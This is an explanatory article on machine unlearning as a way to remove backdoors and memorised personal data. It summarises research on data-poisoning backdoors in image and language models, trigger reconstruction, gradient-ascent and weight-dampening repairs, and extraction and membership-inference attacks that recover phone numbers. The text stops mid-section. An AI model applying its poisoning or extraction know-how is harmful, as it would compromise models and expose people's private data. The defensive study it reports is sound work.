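# Using machine unlearning to remove backdoors and memorised personal data

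## What is machine unlearning, and what do its two uses require?

Machine unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if chosen examples had never been in its training data. The surest method is to delete the examples and retrain from scratch, but for a large model that takes roughly as much computing as the original training. Unlearning methods modify the existing model to try to reach a similar result with far less computing. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015 (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026, *Is your algorithm unlearning or untraining?*). Most early work was motivated by privacy law, which lets people ask for their data to be deleted, and the request may arrive after a company has already trained a model on the data.

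Unlearning is also used in security, to remove backdoors. An attacker who can add doctored examples to a training set can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. A developer who later finds some of those examples would like to remove the behaviour without retraining the model from scratch. The two uses of unlearning need different tests, even though the same algorithms often serve both. Explaining why requires some definitions.

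### The retraining standard

The training set is all the data the model was trained on. The forget set is the part whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is the rest (in practice, often a sample of the rest). Under the retraining standard, unlearning is judged against the model that training from scratch on the retain set alone would produce.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026) define unlearning formally in *Position*, a paper about loose use of the word. The starting weights and the order of the examples vary randomly from one training run to the next, so retraining yields a distribution of possible models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow the same distribution as the retrained ones, and approximate if the two distributions lie within some chosen distance of each other. A common way to measure that distance comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how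 much a computation reveals about any one record. It uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For any collection of possible models, the chance that unlearning produces one of them must be at most e^ε times the chance that retraining does, plus δ, and the same must hold with the roles swapped. When both numbers are zero, the two distributions are identical.

Under the retraining standard, a model that has unlearned a photograph of a cat can still recognise the cat, though people often assume it shouldn't. If the retain set holds thousands of other cats, a model retrained without the photograph will probably recognise this one too, and so should the unlearned model. A model that refuses every question about the forget set can score perfectly on a naive test of forgetting while, as Yoon and colleagues point out, diverging from the retrained model.

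*Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) reviews two objections to judging unlearning by comparison with a retrained model. First, training on two sets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so matching a retrained model's weights does not prove that anything has been removed. Second, retraining produces different weights when an engineer changes the training settings, so failing to match one particular retrained model does not prove that unlearning failed. Both objections apply more strongly to comparisons of weights than to comparisons of behaviour.

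Exact unlearning without full retraining is possible if the developer plans for it. The best-known scheme, SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), splits the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each, saves checkpoints during training and combines the models' answers. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model that used it, starting from the last checkpoint before the example was introduced. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes this overhead as prohibitive for large language models, and the scheme cannot be applied to a model already trained in the ordinary way. Language model developers also usually have no retrained model to compare with, so Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, settle for the looser goal that the model should no longer memorise the content of the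 forget set and should keep everything else.

### Training in reverse

Ordinary training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on its examples. At each step the training program computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Gradient ascent, the simplest approximate method, moves them along the gradient, using only the forget set:

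θ ← θ + η ∇L(F, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L(F, θ) is its average loss on the forget set F, and η is the step size. Ordinary training has a minus sign where this formula has a plus. The pseudocode in *UNO* (2025) draws a small batch from the forget set, averages the gradients, adds η times the average to the weights, and repeats for a fixed number of steps. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to language models. There, the loss on a text is the sum of −log p over its tokens (words or pieces of words), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

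Two things are wrong with the formula as it stands. It contains nothing about the retain set, although the weights that encode a forgotten example also do other work. And it has no natural stopping point, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Many approximate methods therefore add a term that protects the retain set R, and look for weights that

minimise λ · L(R, θ) − L(F, θ)

The first term penalises error on the retain set, the minus sign rewards error on the forget set, and λ sets the weight of the first relative to the second. At λ = 0 the retain-set term drops out, leaving pure gradient ascent on the forget set. As λ grows, the objective approaches ordinary training on the retain set.

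Even a well-chosen λ does not, in general, produce the retrained model. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, showed this for linear regression, where the equations can be solved exactly (they put the weight on the forget term, which describes the same trade-off). As that weight increases, the gap between the unlearned model's outputs and the retrained model's widens. Past a certain weight the objective has no stable minimum, and that limit is lower when the forget examples are distinctive compared with the retained data. This happens because retraining only leaves the forget set out, whereas this objective keeps pushing up the error on it.

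They also ran the comparison on neural networks that read handwritten digits. They tuned several gradient-based methods until each had the same loss on the forgotten class of digits as a retrained network, but the methods' outputs could still differ widely from each other and from the retrained network's. A matching loss on the forget set is therefore weak evidence of unlearning, which is a problem because engineers usually tune these methods by their losses.

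### How poisoned images create a backdoor

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, poisoned a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In some images they turned 0.3% of the pixels white in the bottom right-hand corner, about three pixels in a 32 by 32 picture, and they relabelled every altered image as class zero, which is aeroplanes. A poisoned frog still looks like a frog but is labelled "aeroplane", and the only visible feature it shares with the poisoned ships and horses is the white corner. The easiest way for training to lower the loss on all the poisoned images is to teach the model that a white corner means an aeroplane. This rule barely affects the model's performance on ordinary photographs, which lack the white corner, so testing on them won't reveal it.

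*BadNets* (2017) showed the same thing with road signs. The researchers added a trigger image to pictures of stop signs and relabelled them "speed limit". The resulting networks misclassified more than 90% of the triggered stop signs. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

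A backdoor's attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. A defender needs to measure both, because a useless model that answers at random also has a low attack success rate.

However, the attack success rate can fall without the model's answers becoming correct. Suppose that after unlearning, the model classifies a stop sign with a Post-it as a yield sign instead of a speed limit sign. The attack success rate has dropped, but the car still doesn't stop. Goel and colleagues therefore measure how often the model classifies inputs with the trigger correctly, which is a stricter test and closer to what a defender wants.

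### How a language model comes to reproduce a phone number

A language model learns by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it. Suppose a web page's footer gives a name followed by a ten-digit phone number and, for simplicity, that the model predicts one digit at a time. Nothing else in the training data helps predict those digits. A model that has never seen the page can do no better than give each digit a probability of one in ten, so its chance of producing the whole number is one in ten billion. The model can lower its loss on the digits only by storing the number. If the footer recurs often enough in training to raise each digit's probability to 0.95, the chance of getting all ten right after the name is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%.

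This is memorisation, the storage of particular training examples in a form that someone can later reproduce or detect. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) demonstrated it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which reproduced individual people's names, addresses and phone numbers. Of the memorised passages the researchers identified, 32 contained some form of contact details. The model even memorised some random-looking strings that appeared in only one training document, where they were repeated, in one case only ten times.

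Deployed systems have had the same problem. Jang and colleagues cite the chatbot Iruda, which in 2021 gave out real people's home addresses and bank account numbers, and a journalist's finding that GPT-3 would supply the work address and phone number of the editor-in-chief of *MIT Technology Review*. Not every such leak comes from memorisation. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre…*, reports on a man who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October from customers of cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies, because Gemini and ChatGPT had given out his number by mistake. Unlearning helps only if the number is in the model's weights, but a chatbot can also invent digits that happen to belong to someone, or copy them from a web page it has just looked up.

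Extraction means getting a model to output memorised training data, and it can also test whether unlearning worked. Jang and colleagues gave a model the opening of a training text and compared its continuation with the original, looking for matching runs of ten tokens. They repeated this with openings of different lengths, since a longer opening makes a stronger attack. They counted a text as forgotten once it scored no higher than the average for texts outside the training data, both on this overlap and on the share of next tokens the model predicted correctly.

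Membership inference is a less ambitious attack, in which the attacker already has an example and wants to know whether it was in the training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, for example if the data came from a clinic. In the basic version that Kurmanji and colleagues used on image classifiers, the attacker records the unlearned model's losses on forgotten examples and on examples it was never trained on, trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on held-out losses, half from each group. An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance, so it indicates a perfect defence against this attack. Their stronger version assumes the attacker knows the unlearning algorithm. The attacker trains many stand-in models, runs the algorithm on them, and records their confidence about an example after they have forgotten it and when they were never trained on it. The attacker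 then checks which pattern the real model fits better.

Membership inference can expose a danger in gradient ascent that extraction can miss. A retrained model would give each digit of the phone number a probability of about 0.1. Nothing in gradient ascent stops it at that level, so it may push the correct digits down to 0.001. The model will then almost never print the number, but an attacker who can read its probabilities could recover it by picking the digit at each position that is far less likely than chance.

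Kurmanji and colleagues' experiments show an overshoot of this kind. Their method, SCRUB, trains a copy of the model to move away from the original's outputs on the forget set while staying close to them on the retain set. When they used it to forget a hundred images of one class, the basic attack's accuracy rose from 65% against the original network to 78% against the unlearned one, compared with 54% against a retrained network. They repaired most of the damage by going back to the earlier saved version whose error on the forgotten images was closest to the final version's error on unseen images of the same class. This lowered the attack's accuracy to 59%.

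### Why one test will not do for both

Kurmanji and colleagues concluded that "forgetting" has no single meaning and that each application needs its own metric. To remove a bias, they wanted the highest possible error on the forget set, since the model should never again give those answers. To clear up confusion from mislabelled images, they wanted the model to stop mixing up the affected classes. For privacy, they wanted the error to match what retraining would give. They did not test backdoors. Their closest case is the mislabelled images, because backdoors also involve wrong labels and removing them also means getting the model to give the right answer.

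Goel and colleagues compared unlearning to repair the effects of manipulated data with unlearning for privacy and found that the two differ in their goals, standards of success and constraints. A person's phone number is correct data that the model should not have, and removing correct data typically makes a model somewhat worse. Removing the influence of poisoned images should make the model better, at least on inputs with the trigger, because those images are false data.

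The most fundamental difference between the two uses is the standard of success. A deletion request names the data, so retraining without them is correct by definition, and the only drawback is the computation required. A developer removing a backdoor has no complete list of the poisoned images. Any that the developer has missed are still in the retain set, and a model retrained on that set can pick up the backdoor again, as experiments by Goel and colleagues confirmed. Approximating retraining with less computation is therefore the wrong goal for this use. The developer has to infer from the known poisoned images what the others have in common. Results in learning theory suggest that this statistical problem may be impossible to solve when the sample is small and the manipulation subtle.

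A poisoned image has no privacy to protect, so it does no harm if an observer can tell that the model once trained on it. The defender can therefore do without the formal guarantees that make privacy methods less accurate. Overshooting is also harmless when removing a backdoor. The defender wants the model to assign a very low probability to "aeroplane" for a frog with a white corner, whereas an unusually low probability for the phone number would reveal it.

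A defender has removed a backdoor when the model responds correctly to inputs containing the trigger and still responds correctly to ordinary inputs. Anyone who knows the trigger can check this by adding it to test images. Personal data are gone only when no attacker can recover them with any prompt. A failed extraction attempt is therefore only weak evidence that the data are gone, since a single successful attempt would disprove it.

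### Undoing examples and removing a behaviour

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that the field uses "unlearning" for two different problems, and they propose calling one of them "untraining". Untraining removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set and is judged by the retraining standard. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, treats the forget set as a sample of some behaviour. It is judged against a model trained without any example of that behaviour, including examples missing from the forget set. They class deleting a user's data as untraining and erasing a backdoor as unlearning.

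In practice, the two differ in how much each example matters by itself. We can score this as the probability that a model trained with the example gives its label, minus the probability that a model trained without it does. For the phone number in the footer, the score is about 60% if the number appears on no other page, because a model trained without that page would almost never produce it. Untraining the page therefore makes a real difference. A poisoned frog that is one of five hundred poisoned images scores close to zero, because the other 499 teach the same rule and a model trained without this frog would still call it an aeroplane. Perfectly untraining that one image leaves the model as it was, including the backdoor. If the forget set holds all five hundred, the two yardsticks agree, and a defender lucky enough to have them all can treat the backdoor as an untraining problem.

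Membership inference is therefore the wrong test for a backdoor, because the model may still respond to the trigger even when an attacker can't tell that the listed images were in the training data. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, sort the common benchmarks by whether they call for untraining or unlearning. They place TOFU, which uses invented biographies, closer to untraining, and WMDP, which measures hazardous knowledge, under unlearning. A method's good score on one benchmark doesn't show how well it would do on the other.

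Researchers have not settled on terms. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for removing a precisely specified forget set, which Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". Most of the literature still uses "unlearning" for both.

Untraining is not always enough to protect privacy, either. If the phone number also appears on a page that nobody put in the forget set, a model retrained without the listed pages may still recite it. That outcome meets the retraining standard but doesn't help the person whose number it is. They need something closer to what Qiu and colleagues describe as entity-level unlearning, which removes everything the model holds about a particular person. Developers usually attempt this by assembling a forget set of texts about that person, so the result still depends on how many of those texts they find.

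## How can unlearning remove a backdoor?

What a defender has at the start usually determines which methods are available. A defender who knows all or some of the training examples the attacker poisoned can try to undo what the model learned from them. If the defender has only a finished model that they distrust, they can try to work out what the trigger looks like and then train the model to ignore it.

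### Starting from the poisoned examples

NegGrad+ is the combination of ordinary training and gradient ascent described earlier. It starts from the original model and lowers the loss on the retain set R while raising it on the forget set F, which here holds the poisoned images. Kurmanji and colleagues' settings suggest that training can include only a little ascent. They weighted the retain set's average loss 19 times as heavily as the forget set's on a small dataset and 9,999 times as heavily on a larger one. Training quickly diverged when the retain set had too little weight.

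SCRUB, their own method, replaces the labels on the forget set with the original model's answers. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, and changes a second copy, the student. For each example x it measures d(x), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two copies' output probabilities, which is zero when they agree and grows as they differ. The student then minimises

a · (average d on R) + b · L(R, θ) − (average d on F)

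where a and b are weights that the engineer chooses. On a frog with a white corner, the teacher answers "aeroplane" and the student learns to disagree. On ordinary photographs the student learns to agree with both the teacher and the true label. When Kurmanji and colleagues optimised all three terms together, the loss oscillated, so they alternated instead: one pass over the forget set to push the student away, then one over the retain set to pull it back. After a few rounds they added further passes over the retain set to repair any remaining damage.

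Both methods need the poisoned images, plus clean images to protect the rest of the model. In *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) proposed two simpler methods that need the poisoned images identified only so that they can be left out of training. EUk resets the last k layers of the network and trains them from scratch on the remaining data, called the retain set. CFk continues training the same layers on the retain set without resetting them; the aim is for the network to overwrite what it learned from the missing images. Neither method changes the earlier layers, so anything those layers have learned about the trigger stays. The same researchers found traces of deleted data in early layers, and changing only the final layer removed just a small part of the information.

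They also argue that an unlearning method must be able to learn. Suppose half the images in each of two classes carry the other class's label. A neural network can memorise them all and still score only about 50% on new images. Retraining on the correctly labelled half would do much better, but a method that can only erase cannot match that, because the original model never learned to tell the classes apart. A backdoored model has less to learn, since it already recognises frogs without a white corner.

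Kurmanji and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a small five-class dataset. They swapped the labels of 50 images from one class with those of 50 from another, trained a network, and gave each method all 100 mislabelled images as its forget set. The original network misclassified 56% of new images from the two classes, and a retrained one misclassified 24%. SCRUB reduced the error to 19%, while NegGrad+ and EUk left it at about 47% and CFk at 55%. On a second type of network, SCRUB was again the best of the approximate methods, and EUk made the error worse than before unlearning. The ranking may not carry over to backdoors, because these images had wrong labels but no trigger, and the network had to memorise them one by one instead of learning a single simple rule.

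### Shrinking the weights that serve the poison

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) involves no training. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, start from the idea that some weights matter a great deal to the forget set and very little to everything else. To find them, SSD needs a measure of importance. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) writes it as follows, for weight i and a dataset S:

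I(S, i) = average over the examples in S of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

For each example, the program computes how steeply the loss changes with the weight and squares the result, then averages the squares over the dataset. A high value means a small change to the weight would disturb the model's answers on that data.

A crude method would set to zero every weight with any importance to the forget set. Most weights have some, so this would wreck the network. SSD selects a weight only if it is much more important to the forget set F than to the whole training set D:

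I(F, i) / I(D, i) > α

It then multiplies the selected weight by a damping factor

s = min(λ · I(D, i) / I(F, i), 1)

The threshold α sets how specialised a weight must be before SSD touches it, and a smaller λ means stronger damping. The cap at 1 ensures that no weight grows. Two weights with invented numbers show the effect:

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Value before | 0.80 | −0.60 |
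| Importance to forget set | 0.050 | 0.012 |
| Importance to training set | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Ratio | 50 | 1.2 |
| Value after, with α = 10 and λ = 1 | 0.016 | −0.60 |

Weight A passes the threshold. Its damping factor is 0.001/0.050 = 0.02, so SSD shrinks it to 2% of its original value. Weight B is nearly as important to the training data in general as to the poison, so SSD leaves it unchanged. If α were 1, SSD would select B too, but its damping factor would be about 0.83 and B would only shrink from −0.60 to −0.50. Foster and colleagues damp weights in proportion instead of deleting them so that a weight just over the threshold loses little.

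The defender needs the poisoned examples and one pass over the training data D, and afterwards has to keep only the importances computed in that pass. Computing importance over all of D saves work because the values for the retain set would change with every new request. This shortcut assumes that the forget set F is a tiny part of D, but backdoor experiments often poison a tenth of the training data. If F makes up a tenth of D, I(D, i) is at least a tenth of I(F, i), so the ratio I(F, i)/I(D, i) can never exceed 10 and a threshold of 10 selects nothing.

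Foster and colleagues tested SSD on forgetting whole classes, subclasses and random images, but not on removing backdoors. Because SSD has no learning step, it can repair a backdoored model only if the model can already reach the right answer without the backdoor. That is plausible for the frog, because once SSD weakens the weights that respond to the white corner, the features the model uses to recognise frogs may be enough.

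### Reconstructing the trigger

None of these methods works for someone who downloads a finished model and has never seen its training data. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) addressed that situation. The defender has the model and some correctly labelled clean images, but has no poisoned examples and doesn't know whether there is a trigger or what it is.

The method relies on a side effect of backdoors. Making a normal model call every image an aeroplane would require changing many pixels in each image, but in a backdoored model a few white pixels in the corner are enough. For each class, the defender looks for the smallest change that makes the model assign every image to that class, then checks whether one class needs a suspiciously small change.

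The search uses a mask m, which sets how far each pixel is overwritten on a scale from 0 to 1, and a pattern p, which holds the new colours. Stamping them on an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

For each class c, the program looks for the mask and pattern that

minimise (loss of the model on x′ with label c) + μ · |m|

The first term rewards any stamp that makes the model answer c. The second penalises large stamps by adding up the mask's values, and μ sets the balance between the two. The program adjusts μ during optimisation so that the model classifies more than 99% of clean images as c once they are stamped. It repeats this for every class and flags any class whose mask is far smaller than the median, relative to the typical spread of mask sizes. In the experiments, all six backdoored models had such an outlier and none of the matching clean models did. In two of the six, the method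 also flagged some classes that were not the backdoor's target.

The reconstructed trigger need not look exactly like the original. In a model that classifies German traffic signs, the original trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, and the search found a mask of size 14.7 in the same place. In one face-recognition model, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels. The reconstruction was less than a tenth of that size and appeared elsewhere in the image, but it also activated the backdoor.

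To remove the backdoor, Wang and colleagues took a clean sample, usually a tenth of the original training data, and stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of it. They kept the true labels and trained the model on the sample for one epoch (a single pass over the data). A stop sign with a white square was now labelled "stop sign", which contradicts what the attacker had trained the model to predict. The table gives the results in per cent, and its last column shows the attack success rate after the same training on clean images without the trigger.

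| Model | Attack success before | After | Clean accuracy before | After | Attack success, clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9 | 0.6 | 98.5 | 97.7 | 93.4 |
| Traffic signs | 97.4 | 0.1 | 96.5 | 92.9 | 95.7 |
| Faces (YouTube) | 97.2 | 6.7 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 95.1 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 97.0 | 6.1 | 95.7 | 97.4 | 93.3 |
| Faces (Trojan Square) | 99.9 | 3.7 | 70.8 | 79.2 | 10.9 |
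| Faces (Trojan Watermark) | 97.6 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 78.8 | 0.0 |

The last column shows why the defender has to find the trigger. In the first four models the attacker poisoned the training data, as in *BadNets*, and further training on clean images barely weakened the backdoor. Clean images contain no white square, so lowering the loss on them does little to change how the model responds to one. The two Trojan models came from a different attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to excite particular neurons in an already trained network. Wang and colleagues suggest that this narrow retuning is easier to disturb, so further training on clean images can undo it.

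They also tried switching off the neurons that responded most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. On Trojan Square, disabling 30% of the neurons in one layer cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87% of the time. Retraining worked much better when the reconstruction was imperfect, and it used between a tenth and a hundredth of the computing needed to train a new model.

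The weak point is the search, which assumes that the trigger is small and that few classes have one. In the traffic-sign model, a trigger larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, no longer stood out from the masks of uninfected classes. Detection also failed when more than eight of the 43 classes had their own backdoors, although the search still reconstructed each trigger correctly. A defender could still bring the average attack success rate below 3% by patching every class, without knowing which were infected.

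### Finding suspects while the model trains

An organisation that trains its own model on data from the internet has the poisoned examples but can't tell which they are. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that these examples can be spotted early in training because the model learns them faster. A rule such as "white corner means aeroplane" is much easier to learn than what distinguishes a frog from a deer. For six of the nine attacks they examined, the average loss on poisoned images fell almost to zero within two epochs, while the loss on clean images declined slowly.

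Simply picking out low-loss images doesn't work well, because after enough training many clean images have a low loss too. Li and colleagues therefore keep the clean images from getting there. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, they train on

sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where ℓ is the loss on one image and γ is a threshold, set at 0.5. Above the threshold this is ordinary training. When an image's loss drops below 0.5, the sign flips and training pushes it back up. Clean images end up hovering around the threshold, but the poisoned ones learn so fast that their loss escapes below it. The program then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss as suspects.

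For the remaining 80 epochs, training minimises the average loss on all the other images minus the average loss on the suspects. This combines ordinary training with gradient ascent, as in NegGrad+, and weights the two terms equally. The method needs surprisingly few suspects. If the attacker poisoned 10% of the images, at least nine in ten of the poisoned ones are still in the "clean" part, where ordinary training keeps reinforcing the backdoor. Gradient ascent on the suspects still outweighs this, apparently because all the poisoned images link the same pattern to the same class, so breaking that link for some breaks it for the rest.

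Averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the attack success rate was 97.7% with ordinary training and 7.7% with this method, while clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. On traffic signs, attack success fell from 99.4% to 7.3% and clean accuracy from 96.8% to 95.3%. On a subset of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, attack success fell from 99.6% to 6.0% and clean accuracy rose from 85.5% to 86.9%. The method worked less well against some attacks. One that blends a faint second picture into the whole image still succeeded 25% of the time on traffic signs. The researchers suspect that such triggers are harder to isolate and unlearn because even clean photographs can contain similar patterns.

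Li and colleagues compared other ways of using the suspected images against the *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10. They set aside 20% of the images for this comparison, because most of the alternatives fail with 1%. Training the whole network further on the remaining images left the attack success rate at 99%. Training only the last layers, roughly as CFk does, reduced it to 22%, but clean accuracy fell from 85% to 78%. The attack success rate was 11% after retraining from scratch without the suspected images and 3% with their own method. Clean accuracy was 86% for both.

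The method needs no clean data and no knowledge of the trigger, but the defender must control training from the first epoch. It always sets aside 1% of the images, even if none are poisoned. On clean CIFAR-10 data, this lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Why gradient ascent can move a backdoor instead of removing it

In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) object to any use of gradient ascent. It trains the model to avoid one answer without training it to give a specific answer instead, so the trigger may start to produce a different wrong answer, which they call trigger shifting.

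The problem is visible in the gradient. A classifier gives each class k a raw score z_k and converts the scores into probabilities p_k. For a poisoned example with target class t, the loss is −log p_t, and its gradient with respect to the scores is

p_t − 1 for the target class, and p_k for every other class k

Moving along this gradient lowers the target class's score and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the model gives an image of a frog with a white corner a probability of 0.90 for "aeroplane", 0.07 for "ship" and 0.03 for "frog". If training could adjust the scores directly, one step of ascent would raise "ship" more than twice as much as "frog", because the update doesn't depend on which class is correct. The ordinary training term in NegGrad+ doesn't help much, since it includes no correctly labelled images with the trigger. SCRUB has the same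 weakness when its teacher gives almost all the probability to the attacker's class, because moving away from the teacher then mainly lowers the probability of that class.

Neural Cleanse avoids this by supplying the true labels. Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning (TICU), which works on text classifiers, goes a step further and requires that the trigger make no difference. It takes a clean text x, inserts the trigger to get x′, and trains the model to treat the two alike. The total loss has four parts:

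L = L_clean + λ₁ · L_pred + λ₂ · L_rep + λ₃ · L_reg

- L_clean is the ordinary loss on clean texts with their true labels.
- L_pred is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities for x and for x′, taken in both directions and added. It is zero when the trigger leaves the prediction unchanged.
- L_rep is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the model's internal representations of x and x′, so it is zero when they point in the same direction.
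- L_reg is the squared distance between the new weights and the original ones, which discourages unnecessary changes.

The second term gives a bound on the trigger's effect, which gradient ascent does not. If the divergence between the two outputs is at most ε, the trigger can't change the probability of any answer by more than √(ε/2). With ε = 0.02, the limit is ten percentage points. The bound holds only for texts and triggers where the divergence is that small, and training measures the divergence only on the texts and triggers available.

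The defender therefore needs labelled clean texts and a good estimate of the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues got theirs by running a clustering program on the poisoned training data and looking for words or phrases that were unusually common in the suspicious cluster. When the trigger was a rare sentence structure, they recovered the structure instead. They did not measure how often the program found the right examples, so their results reflect detection and repair combined.

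The experiments compared TICU with the strongest competing method in each of 45 combinations of five language models, three datasets and three attacks. The main measure was triggered accuracy, the share of correct answers when every test text contains the trigger. In 30 of the 45 combinations, TICU's triggered accuracy was closer than the competing method's to that of a model retrained on clean data alone.

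One of their examples shows both the strength of this measure and what it can miss. LLaMA-2 was trained to label film reviews as positive or negative, with a backdoor that made it label negative reviews as positive when they used a rare sentence structure. The retrained model's triggered accuracy was only 79.0%, because rewriting a review into an odd structure makes it harder to classify even without a backdoor. TICU's was 79.4%. The best competitor, which trains the model to avoid the triggered outputs, averaged 66.9%, although its results varied widely between runs. Clean accuracy was 94.2% for TICU and 96.7% for the competitor.

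But the competitor was better at stopping the attack. It labelled only 6% of triggered negative reviews as positive, compared with 20% for TICU. If the test set has about as many positive reviews as negative ones, the competitor must have mislabelled about 60% of the triggered positive reviews. That would mean the model had come to associate the trigger with negative reviews, which is the shift that Chapagain and colleagues warn about. Which failure is worse depends on the application. In a spam filter that let through a fifth of the attacker's messages, for example, the backdoor would still be a problem even if overall accuracy closely matched a retrained model's.

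TICU also failed outright in some cases. With the same kind of trigger on a news-sorting task, the Mistral model still gave the attacker's answer 69% of the time, with accuracy on triggered inputs 32 points below the retrained model's, and the competing method did no better.

### Repairing a model with only clean data

In 2026, a defender with a finished model and a few clean images still has to follow the same steps as Neural Cleanse: find the target class, reconstruct the trigger and train the model against it. *LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) changed how the defender finds the class and how much of the model the repair alters. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weight matrices and adds to each a correction that is the product of two much thinner matrices. Training changes only the thin matrices, which contain a total of 8,000 to 16,000 numbers in the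 paper's repairs, while methods that adjust the full model change 8 million to 87 million.

To find the backdoor's target class, the method trains a small adapter toward each class in turn and examines the resulting correction to the weights. If the model already contains a shortcut to a class, a small correction in nearly the same direction as the existing weights should be enough. The suspect is the class whose correction best combines small size with close alignment. The method runs this test once with clean images and once with images synthesised from the model. If both runs identify the same class, it treats only that class. Otherwise, it widens the search to a few candidates.

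They then reconstruct a trigger for the suspect class with a mask and pattern, much as Wang and colleagues did. If the mask is compact, they stamp the trigger on clean images and train the adapter on them with their true labels. If the mask is spread over the whole image, they assume the reconstruction has failed and briefly train on clean images instead.

When attackers had poisoned 20% of the training data, this procedure identified the right class 87% of the time. Neural Cleanse did so only 35% of the time, far worse than in its original results. Two of the three attacks cover the whole image, one by blending in a pattern and the other by slightly warping the picture, so Neural Cleanse's search for a small patch is badly suited to them.

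Removal was less reliable than detection. Among the models whose target class the method identified correctly, the attack success rate after removal averaged 20%, though it was below 10% in half of them. For small patches on traffic signs, the rate fell from 99% to 7%, but for small patches on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell only from 100% to 46%. Clean accuracy after repair averaged 78%. One competing method reduced attack success to 8% but left clean accuracy at 55%.

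Arazzi and Nocera also tried a harder attack called Narcissus, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels and the trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture. When they specified the target class, the method cut attack success on one network from about 100% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 72.3%. On a vision transformer, a network design borrowed from language models, the backdoor also disappeared, but clean accuracy fell from 52% to 38%. When they didn't specify the target class, both searches missed it on three of the four networks. The method then repaired each candidate class in turn and kept the repair that sharply reduced attack success. This worked on two of the three networks, but on the third the attack still succeeded 76% of the time. An auditor without the attacker's trigger would have to measure that reduction using the reconstructed trigger,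 which is a less certain test.

A defender who has only clean data also can't know whether the model has a backdoor. The method wrongly flagged a quarter of 48 clean models, and repairing them unnecessarily lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 points. Missing a real backdoor is the greater danger. When the attacker had poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the classes chosen for repair included the attacker's true target 42% of the time, compared with 96% when 20% were poisoned.

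## Does it work when every poisoned example is known?

Removing the effects of poisoning is easiest when the defender has identified every poisoned example. Retraining without those examples gives a clean model, so unlearning is worth doing only if it gets close to that result with much less computing. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight approximate unlearning methods with every poisoned example identified, and none undid every kind of poisoning they tried.

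The researchers poisoned part of a training set, trained a model on it and measured the poison's effect. They then ran an unlearning method with all the poisoned examples as its forget set and measured the effect again. A perfect method would bring the second measurement to the level found in a model trained without the poison.

The experiments used two models. One was ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, trained for 100 epochs on 50,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. The other was the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, fine-tuned for ten epochs on 25,000 IMDb film reviews to label them as positive or negative. Poisoned examples usually made up between 1.5% and 2.5% of the training data, which for CIFAR-10 meant 750 to 1,250 photographs.

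Six of the eight methods are gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB, EUk, CFk and SSD. The other two are simpler methods: gradient descent, which continues training the whole network on the retain set, and noisy gradient descent, which also adds a little random noise to each step. Each method could use up to 10% of the original training compute, which meant ten epochs for ResNet-18 and one for GPT-2. Pawelczyk and colleagues call this generous, since a tenth of the cost of training a large model is still a lot of money.

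### Four kinds of poison, one of them a backdoor

The backdoor is in GPT-2, and its trigger is the word "Disney", which appears in 355 of the training reviews. The researchers replaced the correct answer in those reviews with one of their own (in the paper's template, the word "Disney" itself). They then checked how often the model gave that answer on the 58 test reviews that mention Disney.

The remaining attacks have no trigger:

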